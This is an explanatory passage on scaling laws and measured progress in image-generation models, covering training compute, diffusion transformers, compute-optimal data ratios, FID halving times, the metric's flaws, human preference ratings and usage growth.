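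GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter ($D = 20N$), compute is $C = 120N^2$, so the same compute would train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher (280 billion parameters), but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

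Developers had built such oversized models partly because a 2020 scaling law favoured model size over data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to the law's reliance on the early part of training runs. Other researchers attribute it to the small size of the models used to derive the law and to some details of how it counted parameters.

The Chinchilla rule minimizes error for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, so developers now go far past 20 tokens per parameter. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount.

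Similar laws hold for images. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), published three months before OpenAI announced DALL·E, showed that the error of token-predicting image models falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. At the time, nobody had checked whether the same was true of diffusion models.

### How much compute the image generators used

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated the training compute of both diffusion and language models. For Stable Diffusion and Imagen, the chip time their developers used gives an upper limit on training compute. Stable Diffusion used 150,000 A100 chip-hours, and an A100 can do $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so its training took at most $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

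| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model of Ho, Jain and Abbeel, bedrooms | 2020 | $7.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| DALL·E | January 2021 | $4.7 \times 10^{22}$ |
| PaLM (language) | April 2022 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Imagen | May 2022 | at most $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Parti | June 2022 | $5.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
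| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | at most $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| GPT-4 (language and images as input) | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

Chips usually run at a third to a half of their top speed during training. At that rate, Stable Diffusion would have taken roughly 6 to 8 × $10^{22}$ FLOP to train and Imagen 4 to 6 × $10^{22}$, both close to DALL·E. Parti is the outlier, with more compute than GPT-3 and a fifth as much as PaLM.

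Epoch AI also estimates chip costs over the training period at about \$100,000 for DALL·E and \$400,000 for Parti, compared with \$2 million for GPT-3 and \$3 million for PaLM, in 2023 dollars. These estimates spread a cluster's purchase price over its working life, so they are lower than they would be at rental prices, the basis of the \$600,000 quoted for Stable Diffusion.

Epoch AI finds that before 2020 the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of training compute. In autumn 2019, Google's image classifier Noisy Student used $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and its language model T5 used $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. Language models then grew rapidly, and stand-alone vision models "never caught up". Google's largest image-recognition network of early 2023, ViT-22B, used $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4, which was released a month later.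 Since then, the largest models that process images have been general models that also handle text.

Training compute for image generators has also stayed low. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI could not identify any image model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, while more than 20 language models had passed that level. It estimates that Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, used less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, an upper bound no higher than its predecessor's. Some models near the top of the leaderboards came from companies too small to afford $10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI judges that the video models Sora, from OpenAI, and Veo 2 and Veo 3, from Google, probably exceeded that level, but it infers this from their quality and from the chips their developers own.

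### The diffusion transformer

Language models could grow so fast partly because transformers improve predictably with size. In December 2022, Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, asked whether diffusion models would do the same if a transformer replaced the U-Net. Their model, DiT, works on the compressed images of latent diffusion and reuses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. One pass goes as follows:

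1. Cut the noisy 32×32 grid, which stands for a 256×256 picture, into square patches. Patches of 2×2 give 256 tokens of 16 numbers each.
2. Turn each patch into a vector and add a code for its position.
3. Pass the vectors through up to 28 transformer blocks, in which attention relates every patch to every other.
4. Turn each vector back into a patch of predicted noise.

The network also has to know the noise level and the class label. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale a token's activations $h$ to a standard average and spread. In DiT, a small network reads the noise level and label and outputs three sets of numbers, a scale $s$, a shift $b$ and a gate $g$. Each layer $F$ then computes

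$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g\,F\big((1+s)\,\text{norm}(h) + b\big)$$

The gate starts at zero, so at first every block passes its input through unchanged. ControlNet later used the same precaution.

Peebles and Xie compared four ways of giving the model the label and noise level, each in the largest network after 400,000 updates. FID without guidance was 35.24 when the label and noise level were two extra tokens, 26.14 with cross-attention, 25.21 with scale and shift alone, and 19.47 with the gate added. The gate required almost no extra computation.

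They then trained 12 models, one for each combination of four model sizes and three patch sizes. The table shows results for eight of them, again after 400,000 updates and without guidance.

| Model size and patch | Parameters | Billion operations per pass | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 8×8 | 33 million | 0.4 | 153.60 |
| Base, 4×4 | 130 million | 5.6 | 68.38 |
| Small, 2×2 | 33 million | 6.1 | 68.40 |
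| Extra large, 8×8 | 676 million | 7.4 | 106.41 |
| Base, 2×2 | 130 million | 23.0 | 43.47 |
| Extra large, 4×4 | 675 million | 29.1 | 43.01 |
| Large, 2×2 | 458 million | 80.7 | 23.33 |
| Extra large, 2×2 | 675 million | 118.6 | 19.47 |

Peebles and Xie concluded that quality depends more on compute per pass than on the number of parameters. The small model with fine patches matched one with four times its parameters. This relationship does not hold for coarse patches. The extra large network with 8×8 patches used more compute than the small one with 2×2 patches but scored much worse, presumably because 16 tokens are too few to describe a picture.

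Extra sampling steps could not make up for a smaller network. The large model with 1,000 steps used five times as much computation per image as the extra-large model with 128 steps, but had a worse FID (25.9 against 23.7, measured on 10,000 images).

After 7 million updates, the largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256×256 with guidance. The previous best diffusion model had scored 3.60, and the previous best model of any kind, a GAN called StyleGAN-XL, had scored 2.30. At 512×512, StyleGAN-XL remained ahead, with 2.41 against 3.04. Training also stayed stable at every model size with identical settings, which was more useful in the long run. Transformers tend to need a careful start to training, and GANs had collapsed when scaled up.

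In the same month, Chahal (2022), in *Exploring Transformer Backbones for Image Diffusion Models*, trained a transformer and a U-Net for latent diffusion, using 150 GPU-days for each. The transformer reached an FID of 14.1, worse than the U-Net's 13.1 (lower is better). It learned more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and it had 310 million parameters to the U-Net's 395 million.

The two results are compatible. Chahal supplied the class label as an extra token, the method that did worst in Peebles and Xie's test, and had much less compute. Transformers worked well as diffusion networks with the right conditioning and long training, but they were not better at every scale and in every design. They also let image researchers reuse what others had learned about training language models. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and most later open image models use transformers.

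### Scaling laws for diffusion models

A diffusion model's error cannot fall to zero, even with unlimited compute, because many different clean pictures could lie behind one noisy picture. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) therefore estimates the lowest possible error, $J^*$, and fits a power law only to the part above it:

$$J(F) - J^* = \beta F^{\alpha}$$

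The reducible error is proportional to $F^\alpha$, where $F$ is training compute and $\alpha$ is negative. In one fit, $\alpha = -0.014$, so ten times the compute removes only about 3% of the reducible error. The size of the drop in loss is a poor guide to how much better the pictures look.

In *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, first circulated in 2024, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the Chinchilla experiment with diffusion models. They fixed a series of budgets between $10^{17}$ and $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and trained models of a million to a billion parameters at each. Models too small or too large for a budget did worse, so the loss formed a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at the best size. These lowest points followed a power law across budgets, and FID showed the same trend as the loss. The largest budget, however, was only about a ten-thousandth of Stable Diffusion's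 compute.

Developers took up the method quickly. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), the report on a video model from Tencent, describes a family of seven image models, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, that the team trained to choose the right model size for its compute budget. The smallest model performs best at first, and each larger size overtakes the previous one as training continues, so the best size depends on how much compute is available.

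Amazon researchers trained U-Nets and transformers with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters on up to 600 million images for *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). They found that the quality and variety of the images mattered more than their number, and that richer captions made training more efficient. A scaling law fitted on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

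### Abra and the 200-token rule

In the most thorough study so far, from August 2026, Chickering and colleagues at the video-generation company Luma AI built a family of six flow-matching transformers called Abra, with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, and used between $10^{19}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP on each.

Diffusion losses are hard to measure because each training image gets a random noise level. In the 250-million-parameter model, the loss varied between batches by four to seven times as much as it really improved over 10,000 updates. The researchers therefore measured each model's loss on 100,000 separate samples, using a running average of its parameters. They also trained every model well past the expected optimum, to 400 image tokens per parameter, so that the actual optimum would fall within the tested range.

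The optimum was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla figure, and nearly every variant of the fitting procedure gave a value between 183 and 202. As in Chinchilla, model size and data should grow at the same rate, whereas Liang and colleagues had recommended increasing model size faster. In language research, too, an early scaling law had favoured model size, and a later one, based on larger runs, corrected this by balancing size and data.

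For a model with 2 billion parameters, the rule works out like this:

- 2 billion parameters × 200 tokens = 400 billion image tokens.
- A 512×512 picture becomes a 32×32 grid, or 1,024 tokens.
- 400 billion ÷ 1,024 ≈ 390 million image views.

These figures count views, and a model can see the same picture several times. The dataset held 100 million pictures, so the 2-billion-parameter model had gone through it about four times when it reached the optimum and nearly eight times by the end of training. Diffusion models tolerate repetition better than language models, probably because each view comes with fresh noise. At six operations per parameter and token, training to the optimum takes about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

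Why images need so much more data per parameter is unclear. Part of the reason may be that a patch of sky tells a network less than a word does. The results for different picture sizes fit this explanation, since larger pictures cut the same scene into more, emptier patches and need more tokens per parameter. They still need fewer pictures, because each picture supplies more tokens:

| Picture size | Best tokens per parameter | Tokens per picture | Image views for 2 billion parameters |
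|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 165 | 256 | 1.3 billion |
| 384×384 | 202 | 576 | 700 million |
| 512×512 | 235 | 1,024 | 460 million |
| 768×768 | 247 | 2,304 | 210 million |

Chickering and colleagues fitted these figures on models of up to 500 million parameters and assumed balanced growth, which is why the 512×512 row differs from the headline figure of 200. The last column extrapolates the fit to 2 billion parameters.

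At fixed compute, training on more data than is optimal raises the loss only slightly. Doubling the optimal amount raises a diffusion model's loss by less than 0.5%, while the increase was about 4% for the largest language model in one comparison. Too little data seriously harms performance, so when the optimum is uncertain, it is safer to train a smaller model for longer.

By this standard, DALL·E was undertrained. Based on Epoch AI's compute figure, it saw about 50 tokens for each of its 12 billion parameters. Parti's largest model saw about 190 image tokens per parameter, close to the optimum found later. Stable Diffusion saw roughly 2,400, based on its training schedule and counting tokens as Abra does. The comparison is loose, because Stable Diffusion used a U-Net and the tokens of DALL·E and Parti cover smaller areas. But it shows that Stable Diffusion, a network small enough for people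 to run at home, was trained for a very long time.

The rule minimises the training loss, but other goals need a different balance. The best FID requires data to grow faster than the model, while the best match to captions, as measured with CLIP, requires the reverse. Larger models also need less guidance. Chickering and colleagues tried only one text encoder, one autoencoder and one training algorithm, and expect that changing the text encoder or autoencoder would move the optimum.

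In *Chimera*, from Adobe, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a very different network. They used a mixture of experts, which has many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. For images, they found that compute should go almost equally to model size and data. For video, model size should grow slightly faster than data at large budgets. Their final model has 11 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active at a time.

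### More compute, better methods, borrowed parts

Image generators first improved by using more chips, at a scale companies had already found affordable for language models. GPT-3 took about 4,000 times as much compute as the bedroom-image model that Ho, Jain and Abbeel published the same year. DALL·E, released half a year after GPT-3, used 600 times as much as the bedroom model. Language models could not grow at that rate because they were already near the limit of what companies would pay for. PaLM, released two years after GPT-3, used only eight times its compute.

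Compute explains little of the improvement in image quality that followed DALL·E. Imagen used about as much compute as DALL·E, or at most 2.4 times as much, but improved FID on COCO captions from 27.50 to 7.27 in 16 months. Parti's 3-billion-parameter version reached 8.10 with about one and a half times DALL·E's compute. Guidance, better autoencoders and better-chosen model sizes helped token predictors as well as diffusion models.

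Epoch AI's figures also cover the compute used to train the text encoders that image generators reused. T5's largest version took $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Imagen used half of that network as its text encoder. Adding T5's compute to Imagen's own would raise the total by 60% to 90%. CLIP took about $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a smaller addition to Stable Diffusion's total. There is no correct share of this compute to assign to either image generator, because many other projects used the same two networks.

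A cleaner way to measure improvements in methods is to hold quality fixed and compare the compute needed. On ImageNet at 256×256 without guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol's single-stage pixel model of May 2021 had an FID of 10.94. Peebles and Xie's DiT had an FID of 10.67 after 2.35 million training updates, about as many as the pixel model. One pass through DiT takes 118.6 billion operations, against 1,120 billion for the pixel model. Allowing for its slightly longer training, DiT reached about the same quality with about an eighth of the compute 19 months later, a 3.7-fold reduction per year.

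That figure leaves out the autoencoder that DiT borrowed from Stable Diffusion. A comparable one took Rombach and colleagues 66 V100-days to train, and the pixel model took 962 V100-days in all. With the autoencoder included, DiT needed about a fifth as much compute as the pixel model, and the rate drops to 2.8-fold a year.

| Model, with guidance | Date | Compute, pixel model = 1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
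| Single pixel model | May 2021 | 1 | 4.59 |
| Cheapest two-stage pixel model | May 2021 | 0.12 | 4.93 |
| Latent diffusion, with autoencoder | December 2021 | 0.31 | 3.60 |
| DiT, 2.35 million updates, with autoencoder | December 2022 | 0.20 | 2.55 |

The second row shows that no single rate describes the progress. Dhariwal and Nichol's least compute-intensive two-stage model already used an eighth of the compute in May 2021. Measured from that model, the next 19 months brought a better score but no saving in compute.

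A newer comparison uses training loss instead of FID. Ge and colleagues trained their network until its loss matched that of a 2-billion-parameter model built like Alibaba's Wan 2.1, from early 2025, and needed 7.3 times fewer operations. That is roughly a fourfold improvement per year over about a year and a half, though they picked and trained the baseline themselves. Their final model took around 600 days of H100 chip time to train. They report 12,400 days for Z-Image-Turbo, a strong image generator that their model is competitive with on two tests of how well pictures match their prompts.

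### Are these rates comparable with language models?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given language-model capability falls about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability $C_m$ and fitted

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is training compute and $b$ stands for the quality of the methods. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Families of Llama models that differ mainly in size gave $k = 0.168$, so the saving is $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$. But $k$ varied so much between the families that the plausible range runs from 1 to 50.

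An earlier estimate puts the total reduction in compute from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or nearly threefold a year. To find the sources of this reduction, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older and newer designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They could account for a factor of about 3,360. The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together 2.6.

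On these figures, image generation methods improved at about the same rate as language methods, by a factor of roughly three to four a year compared with three to six. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons that apply to both fields.

The result depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues show that today's mixture-of-experts models improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. The two-stage pixel model affects the image figures in the same way. Some old methods could never have reached the new quality. DALL·E's autoencoder blurred fine detail before the transformer processed the image, so perhaps no amount of compute would have brought its FID down to Imagen's, in which case a compute ratio can't be calculated.

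Most of the language gains appear only at large scale. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs is about 8 times in small experiments and an estimated 352 times at 2023 compute budgets. Peebles and Xie saw a mild version of this in diffusion models, where fine patches overtook coarse ones only after enough training. The ImageNet models used around $10^{21}$ FLOP, about one 2,500th of PaLM's compute, so their results are weak evidence of how a method would perform at PaLM's scale.

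Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. Guidance improves images with almost no extra training, but it requires a second pass through the model at every sampling step. Step-by-step reasoning later improved language models in a similar way, and one estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues equates its benefit to that of ten times the training compute. Counting only training compute attributes both gains to better methods and ignores the extra compute each image or answer requires.

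## How fast image quality improved, in numbers

We can measure how fast image quality improved by putting FID scores in date order and working out how long FID took to halve. Two series, images generated from COCO captions and ImageNet at 256×256, cover 2021 and 2022 well enough for this. The halving times range from eight months to nearly four years, depending on which model the series starts with.

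### COCO captions

The COCO series also includes two systems not yet described. *LAFITE* (2021) describes a GAN with only 75 million parameters, built on StyleGAN2 and CLIP and trained on about 3 million captioned pictures. *Make-A-Scene* (2022) describes a transformer with 4 billion parameters that predicts tokens and can also follow a rough sketch of the scene. All the scores are zero-shot.

| Date | System | Method | Zero-shot COCO FID |
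|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL·E | Tokens | 27.50 (disputed) |
| November 2021 | LAFITE | GAN | 26.94 |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | Diffusion | 12.24 |
| March 2022 | Make-A-Scene | Tokens | 11.84 |
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Diffusion | 10.39 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | 7.27 |
| June 2022 | Parti | Tokens | 7.23 |

The starting value is uncertain because Ramesh and colleagues published DALL·E's FID only as a curve on a plot. Later papers list four different numbers: 17.89 from Saharia and colleagues, 27.50 in *LAFITE*, "∼28" from Nichol and colleagues, and 34.60 in *Make-A-Scene*.

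DALL·E's FID was most likely about 27.5. Aditya Ramesh, the first author of the DALL·E paper, also co-wrote the GLIDE paper, which gives about 28. An FID of 17.89 would have beaten the 21.42 of DF-GAN, the strongest earlier system, but DALL·E had the best FID only after Ramesh and colleagues slightly blurred all the pictures. The 17.89 may be an Inception Score entered in the wrong column, since *LAFITE* lists DALL·E's as 17.90, but that is a guess. The 34.60 may belong to a smaller copy of DALL·E that the Make-A-Scene team trained so that raters could compare pictures.

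If a score falls from $F_0$ to $F_1$ in $t$ months, its halving time is

$$T = t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(F_0/F_1)}$$

FID fell from 27.50 for DALL·E to 7.27 for Imagen 16 months later, a factor of 3.78. That is 1.92 halvings, or one about every 8 months. With 17.89 as DALL·E's score instead, FID halved about every 12 months.

The zero-shot series makes progress look faster than it was, because systems trained on COCO already scored much better on it. XMC-GAN, from the same month as DALL·E, had an FID of 9.33. The best score, zero-shot or not, therefore fell only from 9.33 to 7.27 by May 2022, a rate of one halving every 44 months. DALL·E's advance was the ability to draw from all kinds of captions without special training, which FID on COCO can't measure.

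### ImageNet

The ImageNet series has the same problem with its starting point. The models from 2021 onwards use guidance, except for the February 2021 model and StyleGAN-XL, which is a GAN.

| Date | Model | Method | FID, ImageNet 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.95 |
| February 2021 | Improved DDPM | Diffusion | 12.26 |
| May 2021 | Guided diffusion, one stage | Diffusion | 4.59 |
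| May 2021 | Guided diffusion, two stages | Diffusion | 3.94 |
| December 2021 | Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 3.60 |
| February 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.30 |
| December 2022 | DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.27 |
| April 2024 | VAR | Tokens | 1.73 |
| June 2024 | MAR | Tokens and diffusion | 1.55 |
| 2026 | RAEv2 trained with SWIFT | Diffusion | 0.99 |

From Improved DDPM to DiT, FID halved every 9 months on average. Most of the drop came in the first three months, when better networks, guidance and two-stage generation lowered FID from 12.26 to 3.94. Over the next 19 months, it fell by less than half.

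| From | To | Months between | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E, 27.50 (COCO, zero-shot) | Imagen, 7.27 | 16 | 8 months |
| DALL·E, 17.89 (COCO, zero-shot) | Imagen, 7.27 | 16 | 12 months |
| XMC-GAN, 9.33 (trained on COCO) | Imagen, 7.27 | 16 | 44 months |
| Improved DDPM, 12.26 (ImageNet) | DiT, 2.27 | 22 | 9 months |
| Guided diffusion, 3.94 (ImageNet) | DiT, 2.27 | 19 | 24 months |
| BigGAN-deep, 6.95 (ImageNet) | DiT, 2.27 | 51 | 32 months |
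| BigGAN-deep, 6.95 (ImageNet) | StyleGAN-XL, 2.30 | 41 | 26 months |

The short times show how quickly diffusion caught up from poor early scores. The field as a whole improved more slowly, with times of two to four years in the rows that start from the best system of the day. A GAN held the ImageNet record for most of 2022.

Halving times also depend on the scale, which is partly arbitrary. FID is a squared distance, so in the one-feature example, a generator whose average is off by 1 scores 1, and one that is off by 2 scores 4. Calculating halving times from the square root of FID would make them exactly twice as long, so 8 months would become 16 or 17.

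An FID of zero is not a realistic target. *Make-A-Scene* reports a score of 2.47 for COCO's own training photographs against its validation photographs, which serves as a loose practical floor. The gap above that floor fell from about 25.0 for DALL·E to 4.8 for Imagen, with an average halving time of under seven months.

### GANs and language models over similar periods

FID dates from 2017, so it can't cover the first GAN years. For later years, the COCO-trained systems that Nichol and colleagues list form a usable series: AttnGAN at 35.49 (November 2017), DM-GAN at 32.64 (April 2019), DF-GAN at 21.42 (August 2020) and XMC-GAN at 9.33 (January 2021). FID halved about every 20 months over the whole period, but only about every 45 months without XMC-GAN, so that one model accounts for much of the pace.

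GANs had sudden jumps too. BigGAN cut the best ImageNet FID at 128×128 from 18.65 to 7.4 within a few months in 2018. That drop was about as steep as diffusion's in spring 2021, but it improved on the best existing results, whereas diffusion was still partly catching up. In 2021 and 2022, by contrast, several jumps came close together, and the last of them produced systems the public could use.

Language models improved quickly over the same years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, GPT-3 answered 43.9% of questions correctly in 2020, and Google's Flan-PaLM answered 75.2% in October 2022. The error rate fell from 56.1% to 24.8% in about 25 months, halving roughly every 21 months.

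But the choice of measure matters even more on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the best accuracy rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% with Google's Minerva in June 2022. At that pace, accuracy doubled about every five months, while the error rate would take about 17 months to halve.

Points of FID can't be converted into points on an exam, so the comparison shows only that both fields improved a great deal within two years, and that image generation did not obviously improve faster when measured from the best earlier system. The compute needed to reach a fixed quality is a better basis for comparison, though also imperfect, and it fell at roughly similar rates in the two fields.

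### What FID gets wrong

Developers knew that FID was imperfect when they reported it. Dhariwal and Nichol called their metrics "not a perfect proxy" for human judgement and said finding better ones was an open problem. They also recomputed rivals' scores with their own code where they could, because small differences in implementation change the result. Saharia and colleagues noted that FID does not fully match perceived quality, and *Make-A-Scene* ranks human judgement highest and uses FID as a supplement.

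One fault lies in Inception-v3, the network that describes the pictures. It was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, so it responds to the kinds of objects that help with that task. Yang and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to the score. In portraits, Inception-v3 and similar networks gave more weight to things like microphones, hats and sunglasses than to the face.

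This also makes it easy to improve FID without improving the images. Yang and colleagues improved a StyleGAN model's FID by 5.7% without changing the model, by picking a subset of its faces whose mix of Inception-v3's predicted classes matched that of the real photographs. The same subset brought no gain when they measured the distance with several other networks. With ConvNeXt, for example, it went from 78.03 to 78.19. A difference of a few percent between two models' FIDs may therefore not reflect any difference in image quality. Large differences are more reliable. Distances measured with networks that were not affected by this trick put StyleGAN-XL well ahead of BigGAN, as human raters did.

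FID also reduces each set of pictures to the mean and spread of its features, which describe the set fully only if the features follow a bell curve. Suppose half the real pictures have a value of 3 on some feature and the other half have 7, so the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. A generator whose values follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation scores a perfect 0, yet about 38% of its pictures fall between 4 and 6, where there are no real pictures.

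Smaller samples of pictures also give worse FID scores. For example, if 100 pictures from a perfect generator are compared with 100 real ones on a feature with a standard deviation of 2, chance alone makes the two averages differ. The expected squared difference is $4/100 + 4/100 = 0.08$, so the perfect generator scores above zero. The full FID adds up such errors over 2,048 features and a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries.

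Nichol and colleagues removed every COCO validation photograph that resembled one in GLIDE's training data, which shrank the reference set by 21%. GLIDE's FID rose from 12.24 to 12.89, and they think the smaller set could explain most of the increase. This 0.65 increase is larger than the 0.40 gap between GLIDE and Make-A-Scene in the COCO table.

Papers even prepare the photographs differently. Most earlier text-to-image work squeezed COCO's rectangular photographs into squares, while the DALL·E and GLIDE teams cropped them. Published scores for the older GANs also differ, with DM-GAN listed at 32.64 by Nichol and colleagues and at 27.34 in *LAFITE*. Comparisons between rows of a published table are safe only when the gaps are wide.

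Guidance distorts the COCO series more. GLIDE's FID of 12.24 came from a guidance weight of 1.5, which gave the best FID, but raters preferred the images made at 3.0. Imagen's reported score also used a much lower weight in its first network than that network was built to handle. The scores in the table therefore measure images that the systems' developers would not have chosen to show.

In *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues collected a large set of human judgements of realism and found that no existing metric matched them closely. People rated diffusion models' images as more realistic than their FID scores suggested. Stein and colleagues attribute this partly to Inception-v3 and recommend using the newer network DINOv2 instead. If they are right, the FID halving times for 2021 and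 2022 understate what diffusion models had achieved by then.

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) criticize FID for assuming that image features follow a bell curve, for needing large samples, and for relying on Inception-v3, which represents the varied content of modern text-to-image pictures poorly. Their replacement compares CLIP features without assuming any particular distribution.

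### What people prefer

Raters sometimes prefer images with a worse (higher) FID. In *Make-A-Scene*, adding the scene sketch to the model's input during training raised FID from 18.01 to 19.16, but raters found the new version's images more realistic in 65.3% of comparisons. Moving from 256×256 to 512×512 pixels raised FID from 7.55 to 8.70, but raters preferred the quality of the larger images 62.0% of the time.

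To turn such votes into a scale, Nichol and colleagues gave each model $i$ a rating $r_i$ and chose the ratings that best fitted the results, assuming that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

They used this Elo scale to find out whether making GLIDE large had been worthwhile.

| GLIDE version | Guidance weight | Realism (Elo) | Match to caption (Elo) |
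|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | 1.0 | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 300 million parameters | 4.0 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 1.0 | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Based on the ratings, people would find the large model's picture more realistic in about 65% of pairs when both models use guidance. The small model with guidance would beat the large one without it, which is twelve times its size, in about 57% of pairs for realism and 64% for matching the caption.

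The same formula gives a rough comparison of OpenAI's successive systems. GLIDE came 11 months after DALL·E, and raters chose its pictures as more realistic 87% of the time, a lead of 330 points. DALL·E 2 followed four months later with an FID 15% lower than GLIDE's, but the two tied on realism. DALL·E 3 came out in autumn 2023 and would beat DALL·E 2 in about 69% of pairs, a lead of 139 points. The studies used different captions and raters, so these leads can't be added together. Still, the largest single jump in realism seems to have come in 2021, before the public could use any of these systems.

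Public voting sites now do this continuously. On LMArena and Artificial Analysis, two of the best known, a visitor sees two pictures made from the same prompt, without being told which systems made them, and picks one. The site computes ratings from many such votes. New systems often change the rankings. In October 2025, for instance, Tencent's openly released HunyuanImage 3.0 took first place for text-to-image on LMArena, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

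Unlike FID, these rankings have no ceiling set by real photographs, and developers can't improve a rating by adjusting to the quirks of one recognition network. They can still tune their models to what voters like, such as bright colours and a polished finish. The ratings also have no fixed zero, since adding 100 points to every model leaves all the predictions unchanged. A rating of 1,200 in one year therefore can't be compared with 1,200 in another unless some of the same models appear in both rankings.

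Keeping DALL·E 2 in the rankings would not fully solve this. Losing 99.9% of pairs to a much stronger model instead of 99% widens the rating gap by about 400 points, but measuring that difference takes thousands of votes. Votes therefore show which model leads now much better than how much the field has improved since 2022.

### ImageNet after 2022

RAEv2 scored 0.99 three to four years after DiT scored 2.27. The score therefore took roughly three years to halve, about the same as between BigGAN-deep and DiT.

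FID on this benchmark is no longer a very meaningful measure of realism. The VAR paper reports an FID of 1.78 for ImageNet's own validation photographs against the training set, so DiT's score in December 2022 was only half a point worse than that of real photographs. The best models since 2024 have scored lower than the photographs. This is possible because they were trained on the same images used to compute the reference statistics, while the validation photographs differ from those images by chance.

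The remaining gaps are also too small to trust. RAEv2 scores 1.04 with ordinary training and 0.99 with SWIFT. That improvement of about 5% is smaller than the one Yang and colleagues got on their face images by choosing which pictures to count.

The benchmark still helps researchers compare the cost of reaching a given score, as with the one-step models that now beat DiT's 250 steps.

### Use

OpenAI has published counts for its own systems in both periods. When DALL·E 2 first appeared in spring 2022, only 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users had access. In September, more than 1.5 million people were using it, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reports twice as many users five weeks later. The 2026 figures come from *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

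| Date | OpenAI's figure | Pictures per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Over 2 million a day from 1.5 million users | 2 million |
| November 2022 | Over 4 million a day from 3 million users | 4 million |
| September 2026 | More than 3 billion a week | 430 million |
| November 2026 | 4 billion a week | 570 million |

Daily output grew about 290-fold in just over four years, doubling roughly every six months. However, the 2022 figures cover one product that charged for most use, while the latest figure covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the service for outside developers, which includes pictures that other companies' programs request automatically.

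OpenAI's share of the total in 2022 is also unclear. By Stability AI's count, before Stable Diffusion's public release its 10,000 testers were making almost as many pictures a day as DALL·E's 1.5 million users made a few weeks later. Heavy users produced much of the early total.

Growth in use is weak evidence of better quality, because much of it came from adding image generation to ChatGPT, which already had hundreds of millions of users. But people had little reason to make billions of pictures with systems that garbled the text on signs and could not keep a face the same from one picture to the next, so better quality probably explains some of the growth.

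### Did progress slow after 2022?

Realism on simple captions improved more slowly, because Imagen's images were already fairly close to real photographs by May 2022. The ImageNet scores leveled off for a similar reason.

Other abilities kept improving at close to the 2021–2022 rate. Over 18 months, the error rate on DrawBench's harder prompts fell from 51% for DALL·E 2 to 19% for DALL·E 3 with expanded prompts, a halving time of about 13 months. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of systems and an imperfect automatic judge, but this is about as fast as the zero-shot COCO series when DALL·E's score is taken as 17.89.

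Developers now also compete on things FID doesn't measure. OpenAI says Images 2.6 is 50% faster than before, can make short animations, and keeps characters and products more consistent between edits. Its fastest setting takes as little as six seconds. In 2021, GLIDE took 15 seconds on an A100 to generate one 256×256 image, and could edit it only within a region the user had masked or by redrawing it from a sketch.

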